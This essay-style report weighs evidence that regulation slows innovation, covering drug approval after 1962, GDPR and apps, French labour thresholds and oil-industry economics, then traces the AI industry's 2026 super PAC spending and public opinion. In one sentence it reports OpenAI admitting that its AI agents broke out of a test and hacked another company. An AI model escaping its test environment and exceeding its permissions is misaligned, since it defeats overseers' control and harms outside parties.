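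Safety rules from the same period worked less well. In 1970 regulators ordered carmakers to protect front-seat occupants automatically, without relying on seat belts, by July 1973, and all passengers a year later. Only 25 to 30 percent of motorists wore belts at the time, and the regulators had airbags in mind. The industry opposed this too, and had an airbag system by 1973, but the regulators repeatedly changed course. Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007), in *Innovation and Technology Policy*, called the two cases close to an ideal natural experiment, because the same companies faced two demanding federal programmes at once. They cited an earlier explanation, that carmakers had more to gain from resisting the safety agency because it could postpone its own deadlines, while the environmental agency needed an act of Congress. They suspected that differences between the technologies mattered as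 well. In either case, a company's opposition to a rule is weak evidence about whether the rule will work.

### New drugs after 1962

The American drug industry provides the best-known evidence for the claim that regulation slows progress. It also bears directly on Hinton's proposal for an approval system like the FDA's. In the 1950s the FDA reviewed new drugs for safety, usually within months. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects, Congress passed amendments that also required companies to prove that a drug worked.

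In 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman estimated how many new drugs would have appeared without the 1962 amendments. He built a statistical model that closely matched the market before 1962 and used it to project the years after. *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020), a page highly critical of the FDA, reports that the model predicted 41 new drugs a year, close to the average of 40 before the law. The actual average after 1962 was about 16.

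That is a fall of some 60 percent. In the crude model of speed and benefit, if 70 percent of the work was beneficial to begin with, a loss of roughly that size is too large for any improvement in direction to repair. But Congress wanted some drugs to disappear. If most of the missing ones didn't work, their absence is a gain, and the fall in the number of new drugs overstates the loss. Peltzman accounted for this, according to the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago, by comparing what consumers gained from the removal of ineffective drugs with what they lost when effective ones never reached the market. He concluded that the losses were greater.

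Even if his drug valuations are right, his estimate depends on the assumption that whatever drove the market before 1962 would have continued to drive it afterwards. New drugs had already become scarcer before the amendments took effect, and other countries saw declines as well. Chemists may have used up the easier discoveries, and thalidomide may have made companies and doctors more cautious with or without a new law. Because the model attributes the entire gap to regulation, 60 percent is better read as an upper estimate. Still, the law probably contributed, since so large a fall is unlikely to have coincided with it by chance.

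Early attempts to evaluate the 1962 policy, including Peltzman's, met an "exceedingly chilly" reception, according to an essay from the Cato Institute, which favours limited government. The essay also concedes that a drug's risks and benefits depend partly on values that people can't easily put into numbers. Regulators have a reason to be too slow, because people can identify a patient harmed by a bad drug but usually can't identify one who dies for want of a drug that nobody developed.

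More recent work suggests that less regulation doesn't always mean more innovation. *Peltzman Revisited* examined US changes in 2017 that made it easier to sell generic drugs, the cheap copies of existing medicines. More manufacturers entered the market and prices fell. The paper also found that easier entry for copies discourages the invention of new drugs, so the earlier barrier had been protecting innovation, although consumers gained more from competition than they lost. It estimated that the net benefits of accelerated vaccine approval in 2020 were unprecedented, so the speed of approval can matter enormously in an emergency.

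For AI, the 1962 law is a warning about requiring companies to prove a product's benefit before they can sell it. Hinton asked for less than that when he spoke of thorough safety tests. An AI regulator that demanded only proof of safety would be closer to the FDA of the 1950s, when new drugs were plentiful. But developers update AI models constantly, while a chemical compound doesn't change after approval. If every update needed a new approval, the slowdown could be worse than any in Peltzman's data.

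### Apps and the EU's privacy law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, took effect on 25 May 2018. It applies to any company that handles EU residents' personal data, wherever the company is. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store each quarter from July 2016 to October 2019. About 100,000 apps had been disappearing each quarter, but 600,000 disappeared in the second quarter of 2018. Over about a year, the store lost roughly a third of its apps.

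Most of those apps had few users, and together they accounted for only about 3 percent of use. The apps that never appeared could matter more. Developers can't easily tell in advance which app will succeed, so a law that discourages them from trying may prevent hits as well as failures. Janßen and colleagues tested this by comparing the apps launched before and after the law, allowing for age:

| Measure | Change after the law |
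|---|---|
| New apps | −47.2% |
| New apps that reached 10,000 installations | −43.7% |
| New apps that reached 100,000 installations | −40.0% |
| New apps' use, relative to the number of Android users | −45.3% |

The last three figures are nearly as large as the first. They would be much smaller if developers had been good at spotting failures in advance. The economists estimated that consumers would eventually lose 32 percent of the benefit they get from apps, assuming that the law removed new apps at random. They left out the value people place on privacy, and they measured use indirectly, by the number of ratings each app received.

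The main weakness, which the economists acknowledged, is the lack of a comparison group. In the year after the law took effect, 42.1 percent of apps by EU developers disappeared, compared with 37.7 to 50 percent in six countries outside the EU. Either the law affected apps worldwide, as the economists believe, or something else was removing them everywhere.

*The Cost of the GDPR for Apps?* (Kollnig and Binns, 2022) proposed another cause for the decline, which was Google's cleanup of its own app store. Google had announced in December 2017 that apps must meet newer technical standards, and it was removing old, copied and non-compliant apps on a larger scale than ever before. The decline began on 29 March 2018, eight weeks before the GDPR took effect, when the store lost 116,654 apps in a single day. Apple had always removed outdated apps, and its store shrank only slightly that year. Kollnig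 and Binns did not deny that the law made some apps unviable, but they argued that nobody could separate its effect from Google's without data that only Google had.

Their reply seriously weakens the claim about disappearing apps, because some of the evidence for the law's role fits a purge just as well. Janßen and colleagues found that the vanished apps had received few updates and had often asked for sensitive data, but those are also the apps that Google said it would remove. The reply weakens the claim about new apps less. Launches also fell by half on Apple's store, from about 200,000 a quarter, which Google's purge can't explain. The app market may simply have been maturing, but in a survey of 650 German developers, one in eleven said they had decided not to launch an app because of the law, and one in seven had withdrawn one.

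The law may have slowed the making of apps, but it made them only a little more private. The share of new apps that asked for at least one sensitive permission, such as access to contacts or location, fell from about half to around 44 percent, partly because of a trend that was already under way. Kollnig, Binns and colleagues (2021), in *Before and after GDPR*, analysed nearly two million Android apps and found limited change in third-party tracking, in which outside companies collect data about users. A few large companies still did most of this tracking.

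So the GDPR may have reduced innovation a good deal while changing its direction only modestly, almost the reverse of what the emission standards did. This is probably partly because of how the rules worked. Regulators could measure a car's exhaust emissions and keep a model that failed off the road. The GDPR put obligations on the developers of millions of apps, which no regulator could inspect one by one. Of the German developers surveyed, 85 percent complained of administrative burdens, and 38 percent of those who earned money from ads reported lower revenue.

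### French firms just below 50 employees

Many labour rules in France apply only to firms with at least 50 employees, which must, for example, set up a works council. A firm with 49 employees therefore has less reason to invent something that would make it grow. Aghion and colleagues used this threshold to estimate how much the rules reduced innovation, which they measured by patents. Their data covered 182,347 firms, according to the summary in IDP's *Regulation and Innovation*.

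They then fitted an economic model to the data and estimated that the rules lowered economy-wide innovation by about 5.4 percent. The loss to consumers was equivalent to 2.2 percent of their consumption. Four-fifths of that loss came from firms innovating less, and the rest from the rules' effect on the size of firms and the entry of new firms.

The loss fell entirely on small improvements to existing technology. Aghion and colleagues found no harm to radical innovation, judged by how novel a patent's text was and how often later patents cited it. Their explanation is that firms won't cross the 50-employee threshold for a minor gain, but will for an invention that could take them far beyond it. The rules were meant to protect employees, but they also shifted invention towards machines that replace workers, so a law can change the direction of innovation in ways legislators didn't intend.

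The 5.4 percent estimate depends on the model, since no one can observe France without the rules. Aghion and colleagues also cautioned that they had measured only the costs, and that the rules might still be worth having if society values job security highly enough. For AI, the study is most useful as a guide to how thresholds affect developers. If a law applies above a given amount of training computation, a developer just below that threshold has a similar reason to stay below it. The leading laboratories are so far above any such threshold that they have little to gain from avoiding it, but a smaller rival might decide against training a larger model.

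### The oil industry's economists

Hinton compared the AI companies with the oil industry, which paid for a long series of studies on what climate policy would cost. *Weaponizing economics* (Franta, 2021) traced these studies from 1991 to 2017.

The American Petroleum Institute (API), the oil industry's main trade association, commissioned the first study from the consulting firm Charles River Associates. David Montgomery, who wrote it, estimated that cutting US carbon dioxide emissions by 20 percent would require a tax of $200 a ton and would shrink the economy by 1.7 percent by 2020. In 1992 an API executive cited the firm's work in a letter to *The New York Times* without mentioning that the API had paid for it. Further studies followed as Congress and the United Nations took up new proposals. In 1997 industry groups used the firm's results in a $13 million campaign against a climate treaty,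 telling the public that the treaty would "raise the cost of just about everything".

Franta examined how the economists reached their numbers. In the 1997 study, they assumed the economy was already running as well as it could, so any limit on emissions had to make it worse. In their model, emissions would fall mainly because people used less energy. Replacement clean energy would cost six times as much as fossil fuels, or four times in the favourable case, and would never get cheaper. The model put no monetary value on the warming a treaty would prevent. Paul Bernstein, one of the economists, told Franta it bothered him that "our analysis just talked about the costs".

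Hinton's comparison holds up well here, and in one respect it is stronger than he made it. Montgomery told Congress that there was "no uncertainty that there will be costs", and he was right. But true statements about a rule's costs can mislead people if they leave out what the rule prevents. An accurate estimate of how many months an AI law would delay products could mislead in the same way. A careful reader would also want to know who funded the estimate and whether it allowed for developers finding cheaper ways to comply, as carmakers did with exhausts.

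The history fits less well with Hinton's hope that politicians will act once the public understands the danger. Voters can believe that a technology is dangerous and also believe that controlling it would cost too much. The industry used the cost argument alongside attacks on climate science in the 1990s, and President Trump used it again in 2017, citing a study by some of the same economists when he announced that the United States would leave the Paris climate agreement.

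Franta is more convincing about what the industry paid for than about what the money achieved. Senators quoted the studies repeatedly and the bills failed, but many of those senators might have voted the same way and quoted something else. He also noted that other modelling groups, including one at MIT that took money from fossil fuel companies, produced similar figures. The industry's influence may have been wide, or the standard methods of the time may have given high costs regardless of who was paying. Franta disclosed that he has worked as a consulting expert in climate litigation, and readers can check his account of the assumptions against the published reports.

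### Why fast AI progress settles little

Economists have so far studied AI regulation mainly through theory. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Acemoglu and Lensman called carefully measuring its costs and benefits an obvious task for future research. Anyone who attempts this will have to decide what counts as a delay, and that choice greatly affects the result.

Suppose a laboratory releases a new model every six months, and a law adds three months of testing. If the laboratory can develop the next model while it tests the last one, the public gets every model three months late but the rate of improvement stays the same. If it must finish testing first, releases come nine months apart and progress slows by a third. A company that reports a three-month delay could be describing either situation.

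People who favour regulation can point out that AI has advanced very quickly since the first American states passed laws on it. This disproves the most extreme version of the slowdown claim, that any rule halts progress, but it proves little else. If new chips and higher spending would have raised the pace of improvement by half in a given year, and a law cut the resulting pace by a tenth, the pace would still rise by 35 percent. AI would be accelerating under regulation, and the industry could still truthfully say that regulation had slowed it.

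We also can't infer the effect of strict laws from rapid progress under mild ones. A law that makes a company publish its safety plans might cost it a few salaries, while an approval system could delay its main product by a year.

Researchers will also struggle to find a comparison group, as they did with apps. The big laboratories sell much the same models everywhere. If rules in one market change what they sell in all the others, as Hinton hopes, no unaffected market will be left to serve as a baseline. Comparing the periods before and after a law takes effect doesn't help much, since companies prepare in advance; app launches began to fall before the GDPR took effect. The French method, which compares firms on either side of a threshold, needs thousands of firms, but only a handful of companies train frontier models.

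### When slower adoption pays

A slowdown might not always be bad, though the argument that regulation slows progress also assumes it is. Acemoglu and Lensman, economists at MIT, worked out when it might not be, using a model in which every sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new one may have a disastrous flaw. Nobody knows whether it does, but each year without a disaster makes one less likely. If disaster strikes, some of the sectors that have switched can't switch back and suffer the damage from then on. A better technology does more damage.

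Waiting therefore has a price, the extra output that a sector gives up, and a benefit, because the sector can learn more before it commits itself. With the two technologies equally suited to every sector, as in the paper's numerical example, a sector should switch when

*N* − *O* > *μλη* [ *O*/(*ρ* − *g*ₒ) + (*δ* − 1)*N*/(*ρ* − *g*ₙ) ].

The left side is the yearly gain from switching, where *N* is the output of the new technology and *O* is the output of the old. The right side is the expected yearly loss. Here *μ* is the chance that a disaster will ever come, *λ* is the rate at which it arrives if it is coming, and *η* is the chance that a sector can't switch back. The bracket adds up such a sector's future losses, which are the old technology's output plus the amount by which the damage exceeds the new technology's output. Damage is *δ* times the new technology's output. The discount rate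 *ρ* reduces the weight of later years, while the growth rates *g*ₒ and *g*ₙ increase it.

Acemoglu and Lensman chose a 20 percent initial chance of disaster, an average wait of 20 years if one is coming, and an even chance of being unable to switch back. The discount rate is 4 percent. The old technology grows at 2 percent a year and the new one at 2.6 percent. Putting the new technology's output at 100 in each year, their formula gives these values:

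| Years without disaster | Chance that one will ever come | Yearly gain | Expected loss, damage 1 × output | Expected loss, damage 3 × output | Expected loss, damage 5 × output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0 | 25 | 96 | 168 |
| 20 | 8.4% | 11 | 9 | 39 | 69 |
| 40 | 3.3% | 21 | 3 | 15 | 27 |
| 45 | 2.6% | 24 | 2 | 12 | 21 |

After 20 years the safest sectors should have switched and the others should still be waiting. The most dangerous should switch only after about 40 years. If the new technology grows at 3.8 percent instead, full adoption takes almost 60 years. Paradoxically, faster growth delays adoption here because the damage grows faster too. With a growth rate so close to the discount rate, damage in the distant future counts for almost as much as damage today, and the sum of future net damage is seven times as large as before. Most of the benefits also lie far ahead, so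 a short wait sacrifices little. If the possible damage is small compared with the output, faster growth favours faster adoption.

The 40-year figure is not a forecast. The economists assumed an initial risk double the median answer in a survey of AI experts about existential risk, and they acknowledged huge uncertainty about all such values. They also assumed that society learns at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024) showed that this assumption matters greatly. If people discover harms mainly through real use, delay postpones the discovery, and faster adoption can be better, especially if it can be reversed. Chatbots that encourage self-harm may be a danger of this kind, but people plainly should not learn about losing control of a superintelligent system by trying it.

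The model deals with the use of a new technology, which is assumed to improve by 2.6 percent a year even if no sector adopts it. In reality, AI companies pay for research partly with revenue from customers, so slower adoption would probably slow research too. The model leaves out that effect, along with competition from abroad. It supports the claim that a government may be right to hold back a finished product from risky uses, but it is much less informative about whether laboratories should slow down.

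The paper's policy analysis is closer to Hinton's steering wheel than the talk of delay suggests. In the model, firms adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage. A single tax on all users would slow adoption everywhere, but it couldn't change which sectors adopt first, and the most dangerous use may also be the most profitable. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore considered a rule that lets low-risk sectors adopt freely and bars high-risk ones until the technology has a longer record. They proved that some rule of this kind always improves on an unregulated market in their model if firms ignore part of the harm and the regulator knows roughly where the harm lies.

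Other theorists doubt that a regulator should choose in advance. In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (2024), Gans compared ways of steering research between two technologies of uncertain safety and found that making developers liable for harm often works better than restricting them beforehand. Liability is of little use if the harm is too large for any company to pay for. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles studied the case where developers and regulators disagree about the risks and the regulator can't observe what a developer expects, and found that taxes then fail to produce the best outcome. They proposed that the regulator first decide whether a system may go straight to the public or must go through a limited trial, and after a trial decide whether to release or withdraw it.

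## The advertising campaign for light AI rules

Leading the Future, a super PAC network launched in August 2025, comes closest to the lobby that Hinton described in Ottawa. At the time of the launch, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) wrote in *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million* that the network would help counter the case for regulation made by well-known researchers, including Hinton.

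### How the network is organised

Leading the Future is also the name of the network's central super PAC, which collects most of the money and passes much of it to Think Big, which works on Democratic races, and American Mission, which works on Republican ones. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page that tracks the network's filings, lists a fourth committee, Building the Future. It supports candidates who favour data centres and began advertising only in mid-October 2026.

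With one committee for each party, the same donors can pay for contradictory messages. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, found that Think Big had praised a Utah Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA", while American Mission had promoted a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior". The rival network, Public First, is also split by party and tailored its praise or criticism of Trump to the voters it was addressing.

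Build American AI, a 501(c)(4) group, is the network's advocacy arm, and its main job is to convince the public. According to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025), it was set up to run issue advertisements promoting the industry's legislative agenda in Congress and the states. It can also name a candidate and comment on the candidate's record on AI. NOTUS explained that if the group avoids phrases such as "vote for" or "defeat", it only has to tell the tax authorities once a year how much it raised in total.

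The founders copied the design from Fairshake, a super PAC that cryptocurrency companies used in the 2024 elections to reward friendly politicians and punish hostile ones. Josh Vlasto, who runs Leading the Future with Zac Moffatt, also works for Fairshake. Few voters had strong views about cryptocurrency, so Fairshake could pursue its aims without winning a public argument. Brad Carson, a former congressman who co-founded Public First, told NOTUS that the same approach wouldn't work for AI, because everyone has a view on it and "you can't just hope to co-opt a complacent public".

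### Four donors

Four people gave $75 million of the $75.1 million the lead committee raised. Citation Needed lists $25 million each from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and $12.5 million each from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. The investor Ron Conway gave $500,000 to Think Big, and the firm of Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir, gave $250,000 to American Mission.

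Hinton blamed the big technology companies, and these filings support him only in part. The donors have large stakes in AI, but the super PACs' money came overwhelmingly from individuals. OpenAI has also tried to distance itself from outside political groups, writing in June 2026 that none "speaks for OpenAI" (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). Some of its employees had criticised Brockman's gift as an attempt by the company's leadership to block regulation, and in July a group of them said they would pool more than $200,000 for a rival super PAC. Companies may have given much more to Build American AI, whose donors are secret.

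### Raised, pledged and spent

News reports have put the network's funds at anywhere from $50 million to more than $140 million, mostly because the figures count different things. The larger totals come from the network's own announcements and include the nonprofit, while the smaller ones come from the super PACs' federal filings. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* gives the announced total for April 2026.

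| Date | Amount | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | $125 million | Everything the network said it had raised, nonprofit included | NOTUS |
| End of 2025 | $50.3 million | The lead committee's receipts, from its filing | NOTUS |
| End of 2025 | $70 million | Cash the network said it held | NOTUS |
| April 2026 | Over $140 million | The network's own running total | Axios |
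| Whole election cycle | $75.1 million | The lead committee's receipts, from its filings | Citation Needed |
| Whole election cycle | $37.6 million | Spending for and against candidates | Citation Needed |

The network said it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025, but it held $70 million. The $55 million difference is hard to explain if "raised" means money already received, because the super PACs had spent very little by then. Build American AI could have spent some of it, but the group was only a few months old and planned an eight-figure advertising budget to last into the spring.

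Pledges are a more likely explanation for the gap. Leading the Future had said that the Brockmans would give $50 million in all, half of it in 2026. Andreessen and Horowitz gave half of their money on 11 February 2026. If the network's $125 million included both 2026 payments, they account for $50 million of the gap. The lead committee took in $25 million in the first quarter, but the total announced in April rose only from $125 million to "more than $140 million", which also suggests that the earlier figure included pledges.

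The Brockmans never gave the second $25 million they had pledged. The super PAC said in February that the money would arrive by the end of March, but in June Brockman told OpenAI staff that he had "no plans to donate more at this time" and that he felt terrible about how much the group had distracted them. Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*, attributed his reversal to intense backlash. If the announced totals included this pledge, they overstated the network's funds by $25 million.

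Spending figures can also be misleading, because the committees transfer money to each other. Koltai put the lead committee's disbursements at about $52 million, of which $40 million went to Think Big and American Mission. Adding those disbursements to what the two affiliates spent on advertising would count much of the money twice. She also wrote that federal filings show $125 million from the Brockmans, Andreessen Horowitz and its founders. The gifts listed there total $75 million, so she seems to have attributed the network's own total to the filings.

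The lead committee received no large gift after February. Its cash fell from about $51 million at the end of March to $31.5 million at the end of June, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that it had just over $20 million after the November election.

Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* reported in August that the nonprofit Build American AI had about $50 million in cash. It can't have had much more than $20 million at the start of the year, since the super PACs held about $50 million of the network's $70 million. So it must have taken in roughly $30 million or more in 2026, plus whatever it spent. Donors may have pledged some of that money earlier.

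Whether such sums are "huge", as AFP paraphrased Hinton, depends on what they are compared with. Koltai noted that political ad spending in the 2026 elections had passed $11 billion. The total the network said it had raised by April is a little over 1 percent of that, but it is still a great deal for a single issue that hardly featured in earlier elections.

Other groups have run campaigns with similar aims. The trade association TechNet promoted the benefits of AI through a $25 million initiative, described in its *AI for America is a $25 million initiative*. A former White House official started a $100 million campaign to support the Trump administration's AI agenda, according to MediaPost's *Group Initiates $100M Ad Campaign Promoting Trump's AI Agenda*. Both amounts are announced budgets and are separate from Leading the Future's total.

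### What the money bought

Build American AI began its first big campaign on 24 November 2025, with a budget of $10 million. It called on Congress to adopt a uniform national AI policy. The campaign included television, digital and social media advertisements and a plan to organise 10,000 calls to lawmakers' offices in the first week (Newsio, 2025, republishing a CNBC report). Nathan Leamer, the group's executive director, said there was "broad public demand" for a national approach. Gizmodo described the campaign as an attack on state regulations such as New York's RAISE Act, an AI safety law then awaiting the governor's signature.

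Ten million dollars is about four cents per American adult, far too little to change public opinion. It makes more sense as a way to find people who already agree and get them to call Congress. Legislators rarely hear from voters about AI, so ten thousand calls in a week can make an impression even if the callers represent very few people. The campaign can therefore succeed without changing public opinion, as long as politicians believe that most voters agree with it.

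Koltai analysed more than 300 online video campaigns for and against candidates in the 2026 elections and found that those paid for by the AI super PAC networks often did not mention AI. The Texas Tribune (2026) described a typical case, in which American Mission spent about $372,000 on an advertisement for Chris Gober, a Republican running for Congress in Texas. The advertisement called him a "Trump conservative", and its only reference to technology was his support for investment in Texas to "defeat China". An advertisement like this may help to elect someone who will vote for light rules, but it can't convince anybody that regulation slows progress, since it doesn't mention regulation.

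Build American AI also paid social media influencers. In May 2026 WIRED reported that marketing agencies had offered influencers $5,000 a video. According to IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*, the campaign had two phases. In the first, influencers posted about family routines or personal productivity and spoke well of American AI. In the second, the agencies encouraged them to warn that China's progress could threaten American jobs, privacy and security. The suggested scripts had them make these points while cooking or looking after children.

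Some of the posts were labelled as advertisements but didn't always make clear who had paid for them. One creator filmed herself outdoors in front of an American flag and explained how AI helped her in daily life. Others turned the offer down because they disliked the focus on China or didn't want to turn lifestyle videos into politics. Viewers are used to discounting political advertisements on television but have less reason to discount advice from someone they have followed for years, so this was perhaps the network's most promising way to change minds. But the message was about China, and the scripts, as IBTimes UK describes them, left viewers to work out what it implied for AI laws.

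By August 2026 the argument had moved to data centres, which many communities didn't want. Build American AI announced a multimillion-dollar campaign of advertising, research and local organising, starting in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin. One of its models was Texas, where the governor had told companies to pay for their own infrastructure and had paused new grid connections until an audit was complete. The group promised that construction "must benefit communities first". It was thus endorsing some rules, and even a pause, to head off outright bans.

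### How often the slowdown frame appears

Sorted by theme, the network's main statements and advertisements look like this:

| Theme | Message | Speaker or medium |
|---|---|---|
| Slowdown | A "vast force" wants to "slow down AI deployment" | The network's leaders, to *The Wall Street Journal*, August 2025 |
| Innovation | The network will oppose policies that "stifle innovation" | Launch press release, August 2025 |
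| Jobs | The same "vast force" would keep American workers from benefiting | The leaders, to *The Wall Street Journal*, August 2025 |
| Patchwork | Congress should take "a uniform national approach to AI" | Build American AI's campaign, November 2025 |
| National advantage | Demagoguery about AI "would cause us to fall behind" | The leaders, in a statement, early 2026 |
| China | Investment in technology will help "defeat China" | American Mission's advertisement for Gober, early 2026 |
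| China and jobs | China's progress endangers American jobs, privacy and security | Suggested scripts for influencers, spring 2026 |
| Data centres | Construction "must benefit communities first" | Build American AI's announcement, August 2026 |

Only the first of these eight messages explicitly mentions slowing AI down. Two others, which warn of stifled innovation and falling behind, make much the same point. All three come from press releases or remarks to journalists. Eight messages are too few to represent everything the network broadcast, but they fit Koltai's finding that advertisements for candidates often avoided the subject.

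A separate group with a similar name, Building America's Future, was much more direct. According to the Daily Caller News Foundation, its 30-second advertisement begins by claiming that China is beating America in AI and that "liberal states are to blame". The group blamed state laws for slowing the country down, but it still wanted federal rules, calling for "one national rulebook" that would keep creating jobs, lower costs and leave China behind.

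Hinton was therefore largely right about what the network's leaders believe, or at least what they tell journalists, but less accurate about what most voters saw. The claim he attributed to the lobby in Ottawa, that *any* regulation interferes with innovation, appears nowhere in these messages. The advertisements' writers may have concluded that it wouldn't persuade voters. Moffatt runs a public relations firm and Vlasto has worked for leading Democrats, so they would know how to test a slogan before broadcasting it.

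### The case for one national standard

The network denies that it opposes regulation. Vlasto told CNBC that it wants a "broad, national, consistent framework" for AI and that Congress should act urgently, while the technology is still young (*What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections*, 2026). Leamer has described his group's mission as support for a "comprehensive national AI framework", according to The Daily Signal. In April 2026 the leaders said they chose candidates who would back a framework that creates jobs and protects users, families and communities.

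One reasonable argument for a single national law is that separate state rules burden small companies most. Suppose a small company sells an AI tool for screening job applicants in 20 states, and each state requires its own $50,000 audit every year. The company would pay $1 million a year, which a large company could afford more easily. If every state accepted the same audit, the company would pay $50,000, and applicants might be just as safe. Someone could accept Hinton's whole case for regulation and still prefer one strict national law to 20 moderately strict state laws.

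The argument fails if Congress abolishes all 20 audits and requires none of its own. NOTUS called "national regulatory framework" an industry euphemism for stopping states from enforcing their AI laws. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI supported a 2025 proposal to bar states from regulating AI for ten years. The donors took that position before the network existed, but it gives critics a reason to ask what the framework would contain.

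The RAISE Act is the best available evidence of which AI rules the network will accept. Alex Bores, a state legislator who was running for Congress, co-sponsored it. Before signing it, New York's governor got legislators to weaken the reporting requirements and reduce the penalties, which brought the law closer to California's. Leading the Future then supported the final version, while spending about $8 million to keep Bores out of Congress, in large part because he had wanted the stronger version.

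Vlasto cites this as proof that the network does not oppose state laws, and it does show that the network doesn't fight every rule. It also fits the complaint about a patchwork, since two large states with similar laws come close to a common standard. But the network accepted the law only after it became weaker. Consistency alone doesn't explain that, because California could instead have raised its requirements to match New York's original bill. On this evidence, the network wants light regulation that is the same everywhere, and it will give up some uniformity to keep the rules light.

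The two camps agree on more than their fighting suggests. Carson told CNBC that if Washington could produce a comprehensive federal approach, preemption would be "a natural part of our constitutional order". Both networks also favour protecting children online. They disagree about how much a national law must do before it may replace state laws.

### Public opinion before and after the campaign

The network started from a weak position with the public. In August 2024, before the network existed, the Pew Research Center asked 5,410 American adults whether they were more concerned that the government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough. Fifty-eight percent chose not far enough and 21 percent chose too far.

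In the spring of 2025, Gallup asked more than 3,000 adults whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Eighty percent chose the rules and 9 percent chose speed. Because Gallup asked them to assume that rules would slow AI down, respondents could favour regulation without rejecting the industry's claim. Hinton gave the same answer in his comparison with oil companies.

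The question's wording probably raised support for the rules. It included the attractive words "safety" and "data security" but left out jobs, China and how much slower development would be. People who accept a delay of a few months might object to one of ten years. If asked, many people would probably also have agreed that one national standard is better than 50 different state laws, and Leamer could fairly have called that public demand. But many of them might have wanted a strict standard.

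Concern about AI in general had risen and then stayed fairly stable before Leading the Future began. Pew found that the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI's growing use in daily life rose from 37 percent in 2021 to 52 percent in 2023, and was still 50 percent in June 2025.

The public seems to have become more hostile to the AI industry in 2026, while the campaign was running. Koltai cited polls showing distrust of AI across party lines, and Yildirim wrote that the public had "dramatically" soured on AI and data centres. On 3 November voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Chow (2026) reported in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that opposition to data centres helped shape important races.

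Political campaigns drew the same conclusion. Tech Oversight, a group that campaigns against the power of large technology companies, counted 136 federal and state governors' races with advertisements about holding the industry to account in *The AI Election* (2026). By some estimates, the advertisements cost $60 million. From 2020 to 2024, the group had found only two such advertisements by Democrats and their allies. It pointed out that campaigns test messages before spending large sums on them, so their choices are indirect evidence about voters. But the group has an interest in the finding, and many of the advertisements attacked billionaires, tax breaks or electricity prices, so they aren't necessarily evidence that voters want chatbots tested before release.

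The network's own conduct is better evidence, because it had every reason to believe in its message. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that the AI super PACs put only 5 percent of their direct spending into contested general election races. Observers told him that the super PACs had realised how unpopular the technology had become. Build American AI first urged Congress to override state laws, then promised that communities would come first. In October Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

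The advertising may still have had an effect, since opinion might have become even more hostile without it. Other factors were also increasing hostility, including OpenAI's admission in July that its AI agents had broken out of a test and hacked another company, and growing fears about jobs. Hinton's remark leaves out that the rival network was also advertising to convince the public. Public First Action, the nonprofit in that network, told CNBC that it had raised $80 million by the end of June. Anthropic gave $20 million of that on condition that the group use it to educate the public about AI policy, not for elections.

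### What experiments show about political advertising

Researchers can isolate an advertisement's effect by choosing at random who sees it. Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck ran 59 such experiments during the 2016 presidential campaign and published the results in 2020. About 34,000 people watched either an unrelated commercial or one or more of 49 campaign advertisements, then said what they thought of the candidates and how they would vote.

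An advertisement moved people's opinion of its target by only about 0.05 points on a five-point scale, and it changed voting intentions by an average of 0.7 percentage points, too little to distinguish from zero. The political scientists also checked whether some kinds of advertisement worked much better than others, comparing positive with negative ones, different sponsors and different audiences, but found little variation. This counts against the idea that a clever enough message aimed at the right people could have turned opinion around.

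Advertising about an issue may work better than advertising about a presidential candidate. By the autumn of 2016 almost everyone had an opinion of Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton, and most people voted for their usual party. Few Americans have a settled opinion on whether federal law should override state AI laws, and party loyalty gives them less guidance. In 2018 Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments on campaign contact and found that, on average, it had no effect on which candidate people chose in general elections. It could change votes in primaries and on ballot measures, where voters can't simply follow a party, but early persuasion tended to fade before election day.

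For an issue campaign, the larger problem may be that an advertisement's effect fades. A candidate needs voters to agree only on election day, but a group that wants to influence legislation needs them to agree for as long as Congress is debating it. Congress has been debating state AI laws since 2025. An advertisement is also likely to persuade less when viewers have heard the opposite from sources they trust, or when a data centre is being built near their homes.

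Even a worthwhile effect could be too small for ordinary polls to detect. Suppose issue advertisements reached half of all adults and changed the minds of 2 percent of those who saw them. Support for regulation would fall by one percentage point. If Gallup repeated its question with another 3,000 people, chance alone could easily shift the result by two points. One point is about 2.7 million adults, so a $10 million campaign with that effect would have cost less than $4 per mind changed.

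Researchers could test whether the slowdown argument persuades people by showing one group an advertisement about rules that delay new medicines, a second group one about China, and a third an unrelated commercial. They would then ask everyone Gallup's question, and ask it again a month later. The network's consultants may well have run such tests privately. If they did, the slowdown argument seems to have tested badly, since it hardly appeared in the advertisements voters saw.

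## AI money in the 2026 US elections

Leading the Future mostly left the argument that regulation slows progress out of its election advertisements, but its spending could have an effect without it. A super PAC can win votes with other appeals, help elect people to Congress who already favour light rules, or scare those who favour strict rules into silence. The 2026 elections offer evidence on all three, much of it from one primary in Manhattan.

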